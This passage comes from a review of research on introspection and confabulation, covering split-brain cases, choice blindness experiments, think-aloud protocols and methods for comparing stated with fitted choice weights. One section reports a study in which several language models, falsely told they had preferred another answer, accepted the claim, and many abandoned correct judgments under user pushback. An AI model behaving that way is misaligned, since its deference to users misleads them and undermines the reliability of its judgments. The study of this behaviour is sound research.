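Adair and Spinner (1981) argue in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that the results could reflect what participants thought the experimenter expected. Observers who hear a description of the experiment may assume the same thing, so their answers could match the participants' even if the participants knew more about their own reasons than they said.

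The match also doesn't prove that either group relied on general theories. Kuehberger and colleagues found that people could correctly predict the preference for the rightmost item if they had enough information to imagine the situation, so observers may sometimes do well because they imagine themselves making the choice. Participants explained their own behavior better than observers did in later experiments that Newell and Shanks cite, and in the more demanding comparison by Morris and colleagues. So Nisbett and Wilson were probably right that people often give the reasons an outsider would give, but wrong to conclude that people have no better basis for their explanations.

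### Reasons from a divided brain

A clear case of someone giving a reason for an action without knowing its real cause comes from a patient with a surgically divided brain. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives visual information from the opposite side of the person's view and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left half controls speech.

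In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe P.S., a teenage patient. They briefly showed a picture of a chicken claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half. Then they asked him to choose related pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

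P.S.'s left hand had chosen the shovel to match the snow, but information about the snow had not reached the half of his brain that controlled speech. He could see that his hand had chosen the shovel, and he knew about the chicken claw, so he used the claw to explain the shovel. He didn't say he had no idea or sound as if he were guessing. This is very close to the process Nisbett and Wilson describe, and here the experimenters knew both the real cause and why he couldn't report it.

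But P.S. had lost a connection that other people have. In an intact brain, information about the snow would normally reach both halves, and the person could say that the shovel was for the snow. Years of epilepsy may also have changed how his brain worked, and few split-brain patients understand as much language with the right half as he did. His answer shows that a person can fill a gap in his knowledge without noticing it, but not how often healthy people have such gaps. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues looked for such gaps in healthy people by studying choice blindness.

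## Choice blindness experiments

To observe healthy people explaining a choice they never made, researchers need to record what each person chose and then secretly change the result. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to do both in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*.

### Swapped faces

A researcher held up photographs of two women's faces and asked a participant to point to the more attractive one. He laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. But on some trials, he had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind it and slid that across instead. The participant picked up the picture of the woman she had rejected, and he asked her why she had chosen it.

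Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs of faces and explained six of the choices, three of which the researcher had swapped. Excluding two people who saw through a clumsy performance of the trick, there were 354 swaps, and participants noticed only 46 (13%) at once. Afterwards an interviewer asked increasingly direct questions, revealed the trick, and let anyone who had suspected something pick out the false pictures. Including these later detections, participants caught no more than 26% of the swaps. They caught more when they had unlimited time to look at the faces, but how similar the two women were made no difference. Before revealing the trick, the interviewer also asked participants whether they would notice such a swap, and 84% of those who had missed all three thought they would.

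Raters who did not know which choices were real then compared the reasons. They did not find people vaguer, less confident or more nervous when explaining a choice they hadn't made. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of their answers. The answers averaged under 40 characters, or about six words, so differences would have been hard to detect.

Johansson and colleagues also sorted the reasons people gave after a swap into eight categories:

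- Specific reasons mention a feature that only the face in hand had. For example, someone who had pointed to a blonde woman says she liked the dark hair.
- Detailed reasons and emotional reasons score above 4 out of 5 for detail or for feeling, as in "I simply love this girl."
- Simple reasons and relational reasons are too general to fit one woman better than the other, such as a remark that she has a nice face.
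- Uncertain reasons include "I don't know."
- In self-commentary, people wonder aloud about their own choice.
- Original-choice reasons mention a feature that only the chosen face had. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman says he chose her because she smiled.

The specific and original-choice reasons are the most informative. The participant cannot have pointed to a blonde woman because of her dark hair, and the mention of a smile is hard to explain unless the participant remembered the first face. Johansson and colleagues also count most of the reasons in between as confabulation. This goes too far, because some of those reasons may be true. Someone may have pointed to the first woman because she had a nice face. Even the remark about dark hair, though false as an explanation of the choice, might accurately describe what the participant likes about the woman she is now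 looking at.

People explained real and false choices so similarly that Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful reports need special evidence.

### Jam, tea and opinions

*Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) reports a choice blindness experiment with 180 shoppers at a Swedish supermarket. Each shopper tasted two jams and smelled two teas, picked a favorite from each pair, and was then asked to sample the favorite again while explaining the choice. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle. For either the jam or the tea, an experimenter secretly turned both jars over after the first sampling, so the shopper's second sample came from the rejected product.

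Shoppers noticed about 14% of the swaps immediately and said at the end that they had noticed another 6% or 7%. In about another 12%, they remarked that the second sample was stronger, weaker or sweeter but still took it for their favorite. Counting all of these, shoppers detected about a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than a fifth of the swaps immediately.

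The shoppers rated the products as easy to tell apart, at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. Those who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as those who had received their favorite. Hall and colleagues also promised half of the shoppers the product they chose as a gift. This made no difference to how often shoppers noticed swaps of jam, but for tea, those promised a gift noticed fewer swaps, 20% against 46%. Because the gift was small, the result provides little evidence about important decisions.

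People also defend opinions they did not express. In 2012 Hall and two colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers people gave to a survey on moral questions. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants immediately noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, and some argued for the opposite of their original answers. In a political version the following year, reversed answers shifted people's voting intentions.

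Accepting a swap can also change what people choose later. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) had 200 people choose between faces online and then showed them the same pairs again. If they had missed a swap, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. Without a swap, people mostly repeat their first choice. A false reason may therefore become true, as when someone who wrongly says she chose a woman for her dark hair starts choosing women with dark hair.

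### People rating AI answers

Companies that develop language models pay people to compare pairs of answers, and use the ratings in training. Wu tested whether such raters would notice if the answer they chose was swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of answers and chose the better one in each pair. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed a single answer, described it as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. On four of those ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

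Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. Wu had language models sort the justifications by content and checked the results by hand.

| Type of justification | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detected: the person objects to the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recall: the content comes from the answer the person selected | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus's aims that were not on the page |
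| Accepted: the content comes from the answer on the page | 42 (21%) | Praise for a list of steps that the selected answer did not have |
| Generic: the content could refer to either answer | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

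But among the justifications specific enough to trace, more drew on the answer people had actually selected than on the one in front of them. Someone who saw only the page could not have written these, so they are some evidence that people remembered their choice. The people who wrote them may not have reread the page, in which case they had no chance to notice the swap. Eleven people objected at least once, and nine others noticed the trick but described it only in a questionnaire at the end.

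Wu concludes that the ratings used in training are less trustworthy than developers assume. The swaps are weak evidence for this, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary rating work, and failing to notice a swap doesn't make the first choice wrong. A better reason for concern is that participants agreed with the existing ratings of the same answers only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Many of the choices were probably close, and people have little reason to remember which of two similar answers they preferred. Developers could also overlook bad ratings, since reversing 10% of the ratings used to train a program that scores answers lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points in Wu's test.

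### Language models as judges

Wu then gave the task to fifteen language models. Each model chose an answer and explained why. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on preferring the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%.

The models did better than most people, but they could consult their earlier choices and reasons, which were still in the conversation. To find out whether the reasons helped, Wu repeated the test with a first reply that named only the selected answer. Four of the fifteen models now accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected the false statement almost every time, and one did better without its reasons. In the abstract, Wu describes a surge from near zero to over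 50%, which makes the effect sound more general than it was.

Even without the reasons, a model that accepted the false statement still had a record of its choice in the conversation. It may have given more weight to the user's word than to that record. In another condition, the user described the choice correctly but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider. Thirteen models had valid results on this test, and half of them gave in at least 91.4% of the time. The fifteen models in the study included older and smaller ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, so newer models may behave differently.

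### Noticing without saying so

A participant might also notice that she has the wrong photograph but still explain why she "chose" it, to avoid embarrassing the researcher. Hall and colleagues doubt that this happened much in the jam experiment. Shoppers have no reason to be shy about saying that a second sample tastes different, and many were astonished when they learned of the trick. After revealing the swap, the researchers also asked whether people had noticed anything, when the easiest answer would be yes.

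Vogel's review adds that people who are especially compliant or eager to make a good impression do not miss more swaps than others. In the online experiment, Vogel told half of the participants that there would be swaps and asked them to catch as many as they could. They still missed 24%, which politeness cannot explain. The other half, who had no warning, missed 58%, so many of the usual misses seem to happen because people aren't checking. This roughly matches Johansson and colleagues' prediction that most people would catch the swaps if asked to look for them.

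Pupil measurements are less conclusive. In an experiment that Vogel describes, people's pupils widened when they reported a swap but hardly changed when they missed one. A 2025 study by Grassi and colleagues, which Wu cites, found signs in the pupils that some people detect swaps they do not report. Both results could be right if only a few people notice and stay silent, because averaging over everyone would hide their pupil responses.

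Vogel also scanned the brains of 57 people during the face task. Areas involved in understanding other people, and areas on the right side of the brain associated with checking memories, were more active when participants silently explained a choice they had not made than when they explained a real one. Vogel suggests that people explain real and false choices in the same way, but that false ones take more effort because a true memory conflicts with a false belief. Other interpretations are possible, since each of these areas takes part in many tasks. Still, the scans are a reason not to assume that explanations that sound alike came about in the same way.

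A 2021 experiment suggests that people combine what they remember with what they are told. Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain-computer interface to study how people described their decisions, and found that false feedback influenced the descriptions more when the internal evidence about the decision was weak (reported in Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

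### Guided recall

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried to help people recall making their choices. Thirty students chose between faces, and each student had three choices swapped. After two of the swaps, an interviewer asked for reasons in the usual way. After the third, the interviewer returned the photograph face down and spent between 17 and 45 minutes guiding the student back to the moment of choosing. The student imagined hearing the question again and seeing both faces, then described what had happened in order. The interviewer asked how things had happened but never why. The student turned the photograph over only at the end.

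Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after a guided interview (only 8 immediately) and 16 of 48 without one (only 5 immediately). They reported the others later, some after the interviewer had explained the trick.

The interviewer knew which photographs were false. Petitmengin and colleagues defend this partly by noting that the same person performed the trick and asked the questions in the original experiment. They also checked that the interviewers gave no hints about the faces. But an interviewer who expects a student to find a mistake can show it in other ways, such as their tone when asking the student to turn the photograph over. The order of events may also have helped students notice the switch. In the guided condition, students spent a long time picturing the original face before they saw the wrong one, while students who weren't interviewed were looking at the wrong face from the start.

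Even so, the result makes it unlikely that people miss swaps mainly because they have forgotten the face. Students recognized the mistake after about half an hour, whereas most people miss it after two seconds. Vogel's review also supports this, since people who had done a choice blindness task later recognized faces with 84% accuracy. They seem to remember the faces but not to use that memory to check for a swap.

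Petitmengin and colleagues go further and conclude that the students described their choices reliably. Some students said they had zoomed in on a mouth, or laid one face over the other like tracing paper. But remembering a face does not prove that such a description is right, because a student may remember both women perfectly and be wrong about whether the mouth or the hair decided the choice. Eye-movement recordings could test some of these claims, as Petitmengin and colleagues suggest, but they did not record eye movements.

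The students who missed the swap even after a guided interview all said they had chosen by the feeling a face gave them rather than by its features. There were only a few of them, but this plausibly explains why they missed it, because someone who goes by a general impression has less to compare with the photograph in her hand.

### What a missed swap shows

Someone who misses a swap either remembers her choice too poorly to see the difference or doesn't compare her memory with the photograph in her hand. She may still have had a reason when she chose, and might have reported it correctly if the researcher had asked before handing her the photograph.

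The question "why did you choose this one?" also falsely implies that the participant chose the photograph she was given, and she has good reason to believe it because she has received the right one every time so far. Vogel found that the later the first swap came, the less likely people were to notice it, which makes sense if their trust grows with each correct trial.

Once she accepts that she chose this woman, she can answer by looking at the picture and saying what she likes about it. Outside the laboratory, this would often give the right answer, because the features that attract her now probably attracted her a few seconds ago. But she does not need to remember choosing, which fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people can explain themselves as an outsider would.

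Choice blindness experiments do not show how often people confabulate reasons when nobody has tricked them. After a swap, what a person remembers choosing differs from what she sees, so researchers can tell which one her reason came from. In Wu's experiment it often came from memory, even though the other answer was on the screen. In ordinary life the two match, so a reason could come from either. Someone who wants to know what a person remembers should probably ask before showing her what she chose.

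### Choices within a practiced skill

Most of these experiments asked people to make unfamiliar choices that hardly mattered to them. A cook tasting her own soup has a definite idea of how it should taste and finds out within seconds if it is wrong. Vogel's review suggests this should help her notice a swap, because people catch more swaps when they know the options well, have a strong preference or feel sure of their choice.

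Of the choice blindness experiments, *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) comes closest to testing expertise. The researchers asked 100 people to divide an imaginary pension contribution among several funds. On two of the five trials, they secretly replaced one of the chosen funds before asking for an explanation. People noticed 24.5% of the replacements when the new fund was similar and 33.8% when it was much riskier or safer. After allowing for other differences between people, those who knew more about finance were more likely to notice, but the effect looks small. The simple correlation between financial knowledge and noticing was only 0.09, and people who already had a pension noticed slightly less often than others. The participants were mostly young adults from university campuses and were not chosen for financial expertise.

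Vogel lists more than 60 choice blindness studies up to 2024, on subjects ranging from chocolate to police lineups, but none is about a professional skill. So it is still unknown how often experts would miss a swap in their own field.

Feedback from one's own movements can also mislead. Vogel had 80 people drag a cursor to the face they preferred. Sometimes the program pushed the cursor to the other face but still displayed the preferred one. People very confidently rejected the face they had preferred in 59% of these cases, and were much less likely to choose it later. They seem to have reasoned that the result must be wrong because their hand had gone to the wrong place. Someone with a practiced skill may quickly notice a slip of the hand, but could misjudge the result for the same reason.

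If someone secretly swapped the cook's soup for a saltier one, she would probably notice at the first spoonful. That would show she knows how her soup should taste, but she could still be wrong in thinking she had stopped salting it because of the ham.

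## How thinking aloud works and when it is accurate

People who think aloud report a thought while it is still in working memory, before anyone asks them for a reason or shows them what they supposedly chose. If the cook had thought aloud while she salted the soup, nobody would need to ask her later whether she had thought of the ham. These reports can still be inaccurate, and Ericsson and Simon tried to predict when by modeling how people turn thoughts into speech.

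### Three levels of speech

In the model, Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of report by what a person has to do to a thought before saying it:

- Level 1: The thought is already in words, and she says it as it stands. Someone multiplying in her head thinks "one forty-four" and says "one forty-four." This should neither change her thinking nor slow it down.
- Level 2: The thought is in another form, such as a mental picture, and she has to find words for it. This takes time and she may leave things out, but her thoughts should still come in the same order.
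- Level 3: She selects, describes or explains her thoughts. If researchers ask a driver to mention only hazards, she has to check whether each thing she notices counts as one. If they ask for a reason for every move in a puzzle, she has to come up with reasons that might never have occurred to her. These extra thoughts also enter working memory, so they can change what she does next.

Suppose the trainee has a lentil soup recipe for six people and has to cook it for fifteen. He thinks aloud, and a coder sorts his remarks by level:

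| What he says | Level | The coder's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Six into fifteen, two and a half." | 1 | Most people do mental arithmetic in words |
| "Two forty. Four eighty, one twenty, six hundred." | 1 | These are grams of lentils, in the order he would work them out |
| "The wide one. Up to the rivets." | 2 | He seems to be picturing a pot and how full it will be |
| "I doubled it and added half, because that's easier than multiplying by two and a half." | 3 | He is explaining a step that he has already finished |

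The last remark may well be true. If he had muttered "double it, easier" before doing the sum, the coder would probably have coded it as level 1, because those words could have been the plan itself. But nobody can observe what happens between a thought and the words for it, so the coder must guess the level from the wording, the timing and the task. Ericsson and Simon mostly apply the levels to whole sets of instructions, which is easier because researchers know what they asked people to do.

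### Getting people to talk

The usual instruction is short. In *The Think Aloud Method* (1994), van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg suggest asking people to solve the problem and try to say everything that goes through their mind. They advise against "tell me what you think," which people may take as a request for their opinion. Students are especially likely to start explaining, as they would at the blackboard, so one researcher, quoted by Ericsson in *Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement* (1987), told them to pretend that nobody else was in the room.

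People then practice on something easy, such as counting the windows in their parents' house from memory. Another warm-up is to work out the price of a wine bottle when the bottle and wine together cost £5 and the wine costs £4.50 more than the bottle. Most people talk quite automatically after a few minutes to a quarter of an hour. Van Someren and colleagues recommend stopping with anyone who still finds it hard by then. This is sensible, but published records therefore come from people who find it fairly easy to put their thoughts into words.

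During the task, the researcher stays quiet and says "keep on talking" only when the person falls silent. Staying quiet is hard for a researcher who knows the answer and can see the person going wrong. Reminders are rarely necessary, at least with students; Russo and colleagues gave about one for every 50 problems.

Someone then types out the recording word for word, including hesitations and long pauses, which takes about ten times as long as the session. A coder divides the text into statements and gives each one a code. Ericsson does this with a 1940 transcript of a person rearranging the letters NPEHPA into a word ("happen"). He codes "probably PH goes together" as a constraint on the answer, and "nap" and "people" as attempts at it. A second coder usually checks some of the work. Russo and colleagues had a tenth of their transcripts checked this way, and agreement ranged from .76 to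 .93 depending on the task, where 1 would be perfect.

Ericsson limits what researchers can infer from a coded statement. If the trainee says "four eighty," they can infer that he had that number in mind, but if he says "I always double first," they can infer only that he believed this when he said it.

### Conditions for accuracy

The model also implies several conditions for an accurate report. First, the task has to leave something in working memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 will at some point have 315 in mind, but recognizing a familiar object takes perhaps a tenth of a second and leaves no intermediate steps to report. Van Someren and colleagues therefore recommend problems too hard to solve automatically, which excludes a compiled skill like the cook's salting.

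The steps also have to be slow enough to talk about. Ericsson and Simon expect that people can report steps that last about a second or two. If thoughts come faster, the next one arrives before the person has finished saying the last. For tasks that take 5 to 30 seconds, Ericsson suggests letting people work silently and recall their thoughts immediately afterwards.

Thinking aloud works best when the thoughts are easy to put into words and the task leaves some working memory free. Describing how two broths differ, for example, is harder than saying which of two objects is wider. People also tend to go quiet when a task becomes difficult, which is often the moment that interests the researcher most.

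Researchers should ask people what they were thinking rather than why they acted, since people often have to infer their reasons. They should also ask soon after the thoughts occur. Storing new information in lasting memory takes around 8 to 10 seconds of attention, so many passing thoughts are never stored there. After a series of similar problems, a person may also recall a thought from a different problem than the one being asked about.

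People must also be willing to say what they think, a condition that does not follow from the model. A chess player who thought aloud during a match would give away her plans. Van Someren and colleagues warn that experts may reason more neatly than usual because they don't want anyone to hear how much they rely on routine.

Most of these problems cause omissions. False statements are more likely when researchers ask for reasons or wait too long, and a think-aloud session that follows the procedure avoids both.

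### Whether talking changes the thinking

An accurate record of someone's thoughts has limited use if talking has changed them. In 1973 Karpf compared 40 people who thought aloud with 20 who worked silently. They saw pairs of letters that differed in size, color and other features, and had to work out which feature mattered. People in the two groups solved equally many problems, but those who talked took about 50% longer. The model predicts this result for level 2, since people had to find words for what they saw.

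The extra time in such studies seems to go mainly into speaking. Deffner and Ericsson found that people thinking aloud talk in quick bursts and are silent for most of the session. After subtracting the talking time, they found that those who thought aloud took no longer on average than those who worked silently.

Explaining, by contrast, can improve performance. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, people move a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Gagné and Smith asked some people to give a reason for each move while they practiced. This group solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves than people who gave no reasons, and did much better on a harder version later. Wilder and Harvey then found that people who only thought of reasons, without saying them, also needed fewer moves, so the improvement came from thinking of reasons rather than from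 speaking.

In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. For pure thinking aloud, the correlation between talking and performance was −.03, indistinguishable from zero. People asked for descriptions or explanations did better than those who worked silently. Most of these results agree with the model, but *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a later review, notes that the effect of thinking aloud may depend on the task.

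The experiment by Russo and colleagues is a good example. Compared with working silently, thinking aloud had these effects on their 24 students:

| Task | Change in accuracy | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between gambles | up 20 percentage points | 22% longer |
| Adding three three-digit numbers | down 14 percentage points | 7% longer* |
| Anagrams | no reliable change | 44% longer |
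| Completing visual patterns | no reliable change | 7% longer* |

*Small enough to be due to chance.

In the gambling task, students had to say which of two gambles paid more on average, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30. The multiplication is tedious, so it is tempting to estimate. Russo and colleagues suspect that students did more of the multiplication when they knew someone would hear their shortcuts. If so, the students tried harder because someone was listening, and putting their thoughts into words did not disrupt them. This is just as much of a problem for a researcher who wants to know how people choose when nobody is listening.

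Each accuracy figure comes from only six students, so a few who were good at arithmetic could have affected the results, even though each solved 45 problems. The experiment still shows how an average can hide opposite effects. The gain on gambles and the loss on addition largely cancel out, and Russo and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy across the four tasks together. An average near zero across 94 studies could hide similar gains and losses. The meta-analysis is a good reason to expect thinking aloud to have little effect in general, but a researcher with a new task should still test some people in silence, as Russo and colleagues advise.

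Researchers sometimes settle for a rougher check of whether thinking aloud changes performance. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* compares two studies, only one of which used thinking aloud. On the questions the studies shared, participants got 54% right in one and 58% in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is reassuring but inconclusive, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

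The psychologist Jonathan Schooler replied to the meta-analysis in the same year. He considered thinking aloud a scientifically rigorous form of introspection, but objected that it captures thoughts that are already in words much better than thoughts that are still half-formed. He also pointed to findings that putting things into words makes people worse at some tasks. In one experiment, people who talked as they worked did worse on insight problems, in which the solution tends to come suddenly, but did as well as others on ordinary problems. This result is harder to reconcile with the model than the benefits of giving reasons for moves in a puzzle, because nobody had asked these people to explain themselves.

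Giving reasons can also do harm, as it seems to have done in Wilson and Schooler's jam experiment. People who have to give reasons may look for the option that is easiest to defend instead of the best one. Giving reasons probably helps in the Tower of Hanoi because the puzzle rewards planning, which matters much less in a judgment of taste.

### Reporting during or after the task

Russo and colleagues also had students solve problems silently and report their thoughts immediately afterwards. Those who had only their own answers in front of them made an average of 4.6 statements about each visual pattern, compared with 17.7 from students who had thought aloud, and 7.6 about each addition, compared with 10.1. For addition, they mentioned 82% fewer of the early steps than students who thought aloud, but only 30% fewer of the conclusions near the end.

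Other students saw the problem again while they reported. They averaged 13.3 statements per addition, more than the students who had talked while adding. Russo and colleagues suspect that these students partly worked out the sum again and described that instead of their original thinking. This is plausible, but nobody had a record of what they originally thought. The students who talked while adding may also have left out some steps because the sum took up most of their working memory. It seems clear that seeing the problem again can help people invent a step as well as remember one.

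*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found a similar difference in how people describe decisions. Those who talked while deciding said more overall, and more about the steps between seeing the problem and making a choice. Those who reported afterwards said more about the final choice, which could help a researcher interested in the choice itself. But the choice blindness experiments found that people can talk at length about an option without remembering how they chose it, so the additional statements may not be additional memories.

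### What unchanged performance leaves open

Schooler also objected that even if thinking aloud never affected anyone's performance, that wouldn't show that what people said was true or complete. In a series of studies that Ericsson and Simon describe, some teenagers sang "la, la" while they worked on an intelligence test. They did as well, and as quickly, as others who silently told themselves how the figures were alike or different, yet their singing revealed nothing about how they solved the problems.

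Russo and colleagues make the same point about ordinary reports. People rarely misreport the answer to a problem, so most of a report could be wrong while the number of correct answers stays the same. People's thinking can also change without affecting the result. Biehal and Chakravarti found that people who talked while choosing a product picked the same options as people who chose silently. But judging from how both groups made a later choice, those who had talked compared the products more feature by feature and less brand by brand.

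To check whether a report is true, researchers need other evidence about the same thoughts, such as how long they took. Hamilton and Sanford (1978), whose work Ericsson describes, asked people whether pairs of letters were in alphabetical order. People were slower when the letters were close together in the alphabet. After some decisions, they said they had known the answer immediately. After others, they said they had run through part of the alphabet, such as L, M, N, O for the pair MO. These reports suggested that people made the decisions in different ways, rather than making them all in the same way and finding some pairs harder.

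Hamilton and Sanford then analyzed the two kinds of trial separately. When people said they had recited letters, their response times rose steadily with the number of letters, at about the speed at which people normally recite the alphabet. When they said they had known immediately, the distance between the letters made no difference. The simpler of two possible explanations is that the reports were largely true. The other is that people noticed they had been slow and guessed that they must have recited something, but they would have needed a very good sense of time to do this, because the decisions took less than two seconds on average.

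In other tasks, researchers can compare what people say with what they do next. The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles in a frame with one empty space, and the aim is to slide them into order. People often say they want to get tile 1 into its corner first. If they mean it, their next moves should bring the tile closer to that corner, even if this disturbs other tiles.

Errors in what people say while thinking aloud can be just as informative. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 should carry a 2 after working out that 4 times 6 is 24. If she says "carry the 3" and makes no other mistake, she should get 874 instead of 864. If she gets 864 anyway, she either corrected herself without saying so or wasn't using the number she mentioned.

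Reports can also predict later decisions. Einhorn and colleagues listened to one person think aloud while rating breakfast cereals, and derived rules from what the person said. The rules predicted the person's ratings of new cereals as accurately as a statistical formula based on the earlier ratings did. This is good evidence that the remarks contained the information behind the ratings. It doesn't prove that the person went through the steps in the rules, because the formula predicted the ratings equally well without describing any thoughts.

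Eye movements can show what someone looked at and in what order, but they need interpretation too. As *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* notes, a reader whose eyes move between several passages may be comparing them or summarizing them. What she says can settle which she was doing, and her eye movements can show whether she looked at the passages she mentions.

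Omissions are harder to detect because a report can pass all of these checks and still leave out something important. In 1935 Rees and Israel gave people a long series of anagrams that could all be solved by taking the fifth letter, then the fourth, then the first three. This pattern turns ILSAN into "nails," although the letters also spell "snail" and "slain." When an anagram had several solutions, people tended to find the one that fit the pattern, but they didn't report noticing any pattern. They did notice when the anagrams followed a more complicated pattern. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the simple rearrangement had become automatic and left nothing in working memory. The solvers' reports may have been entirely accurate, but they left out the pattern's influence, which showed only in the solutions people found.

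## Comparing stated reasons with what drove the choices

Rees and Israel found the pattern's influence only because they had arranged the anagrams themselves and could look for it in the answers. Researchers can test the reasons people give in a similar way. They make up the options, vary each feature that might matter, and work out from a person's choices how much each one did. Then they ask the person what mattered and compare the answer with what the choices showed.

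### Fitting weights to choices

Suppose the cook is choosing a ham for her soup. A researcher gives her 100 pairs of cards, each describing a ham's smokiness, price, saltiness and leanness on scales from 0 to 1, and she picks one ham from each pair. He assumes that each attribute has a weight, positive if she wants more of it and negative if she wants less. To compare hams A and B, he multiplies each weight (w) by the difference between the two hams' scores (a and b) and adds up the results:

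D = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + w₃(a₃ − b₃) + w₄(a₄ − b₄)

The probability that she picks ham A then depends on D:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD))

When D is 0, she is equally likely to pick either ham. The number β shows how consistently she follows her weights. If β is 0 she picks at random, and if it is very large she almost always picks the ham with the higher total. One pair might look like this:

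| Attribute | Ham A | Ham B | Difference | Her weight | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokiness | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Price | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| Saltiness | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| Leanness | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

The last column adds up to 0.13. If β is 5, she has about a 66% chance of picking ham A, which is smokier but costs more.

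The researcher doesn't know her weights in advance, so he has a computer search for the values that make her 100 actual choices most likely. This works only if the attributes vary separately. If the smokier ham were always the leaner one too, he couldn't tell whether she wanted smokiness or leanness.

### Scoring the report against an outsider's

The researcher asks the cook how much each attribute mattered to her. He also shows the trainee all 100 pairs, tells him which ham she picked each time, and asks him to guess how much each attribute mattered to her.

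| Attribute | Weight fitted to her choices | Her report | Trainee's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokiness | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Price | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Saltiness | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Leanness | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Her score is the correlation between the fitted weights (w) and the weights she stated (s), where w̄ and s̄ are the averages of each set:

r = Σ(w − w̄)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(w − w̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²] = 0.75 / √(1.09 × 0.90) = 0.76

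The high correlation looks like good self-knowledge, even though she named saltiness as the most important attribute and almost left out price. With so few attributes, getting one or two right is enough for a high correlation. A correlation also ignores scale, so halving all her numbers would not change it. Researchers therefore often report the average gap between the two sets as well, which is about 0.33 here.

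The trainee's guesses correlate with the fitted weights at 0.96 and hers at 0.76, so he described her choices better than she did. She could have reached her score by noticing what she cared about as she chose, by working it out afterward from her choices, or by relying on what she knows about how cooks buy ham. The trainee can use the last two methods as well as she can, at least if he knows as much about ham. Her accuracy would therefore be evidence of privileged access only if she did better than him. His better score doesn't prove that she lacks such access, since she may have had it and trusted her theory about salt instead.

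### Homes and films

Morris and colleagues used this approach in five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of the studies, 723 people each made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes. Two of these studies used imaginary homes to rent, which differed in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, described by users' ratings of qualities such as plot and dialogue. Participants in the film study later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. In the other two studies, 421 observers each saw the choices of one person from the first home study or the film study.

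The researchers did not assume that everyone weighs up all nine attributes. They allowed for three shortcuts:

- going by a single attribute
- counting several attributes equally and ignoring the rest
- noting which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much

Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which makes six possible methods including the full weighted sum. Only 40% of participants used the full sum. After making their choices, participants read a description of each shortcut and said how well it matched what they had done. They also reported their weights.

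| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| People who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

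Participants reported their weights more accurately than their methods. Most got at least one shortcut wrong, although they got the whole method right two to three times as often as they would have by guessing at random (one time in six).

The observers did worse even though only they earned a bonus for accuracy. Participants' own reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' guesses did for the homes, and five times as much for the films. This is the best evidence so far that people have some privileged access to how they choose. But the observers' guesses were still partly right, so some of the participants' accuracy may also have come from inference.

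Participants may also have drawn on private knowledge of their past, like the man who hates being slapped on the back, but Morris and colleagues think this explains little of the difference. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they shared the participant's demographics. The finding about experience is more convincing, because someone who has rented many homes should have more memories to draw on. The demographic check is weak, since two people of the same age and sex can feel very differently about small homes.

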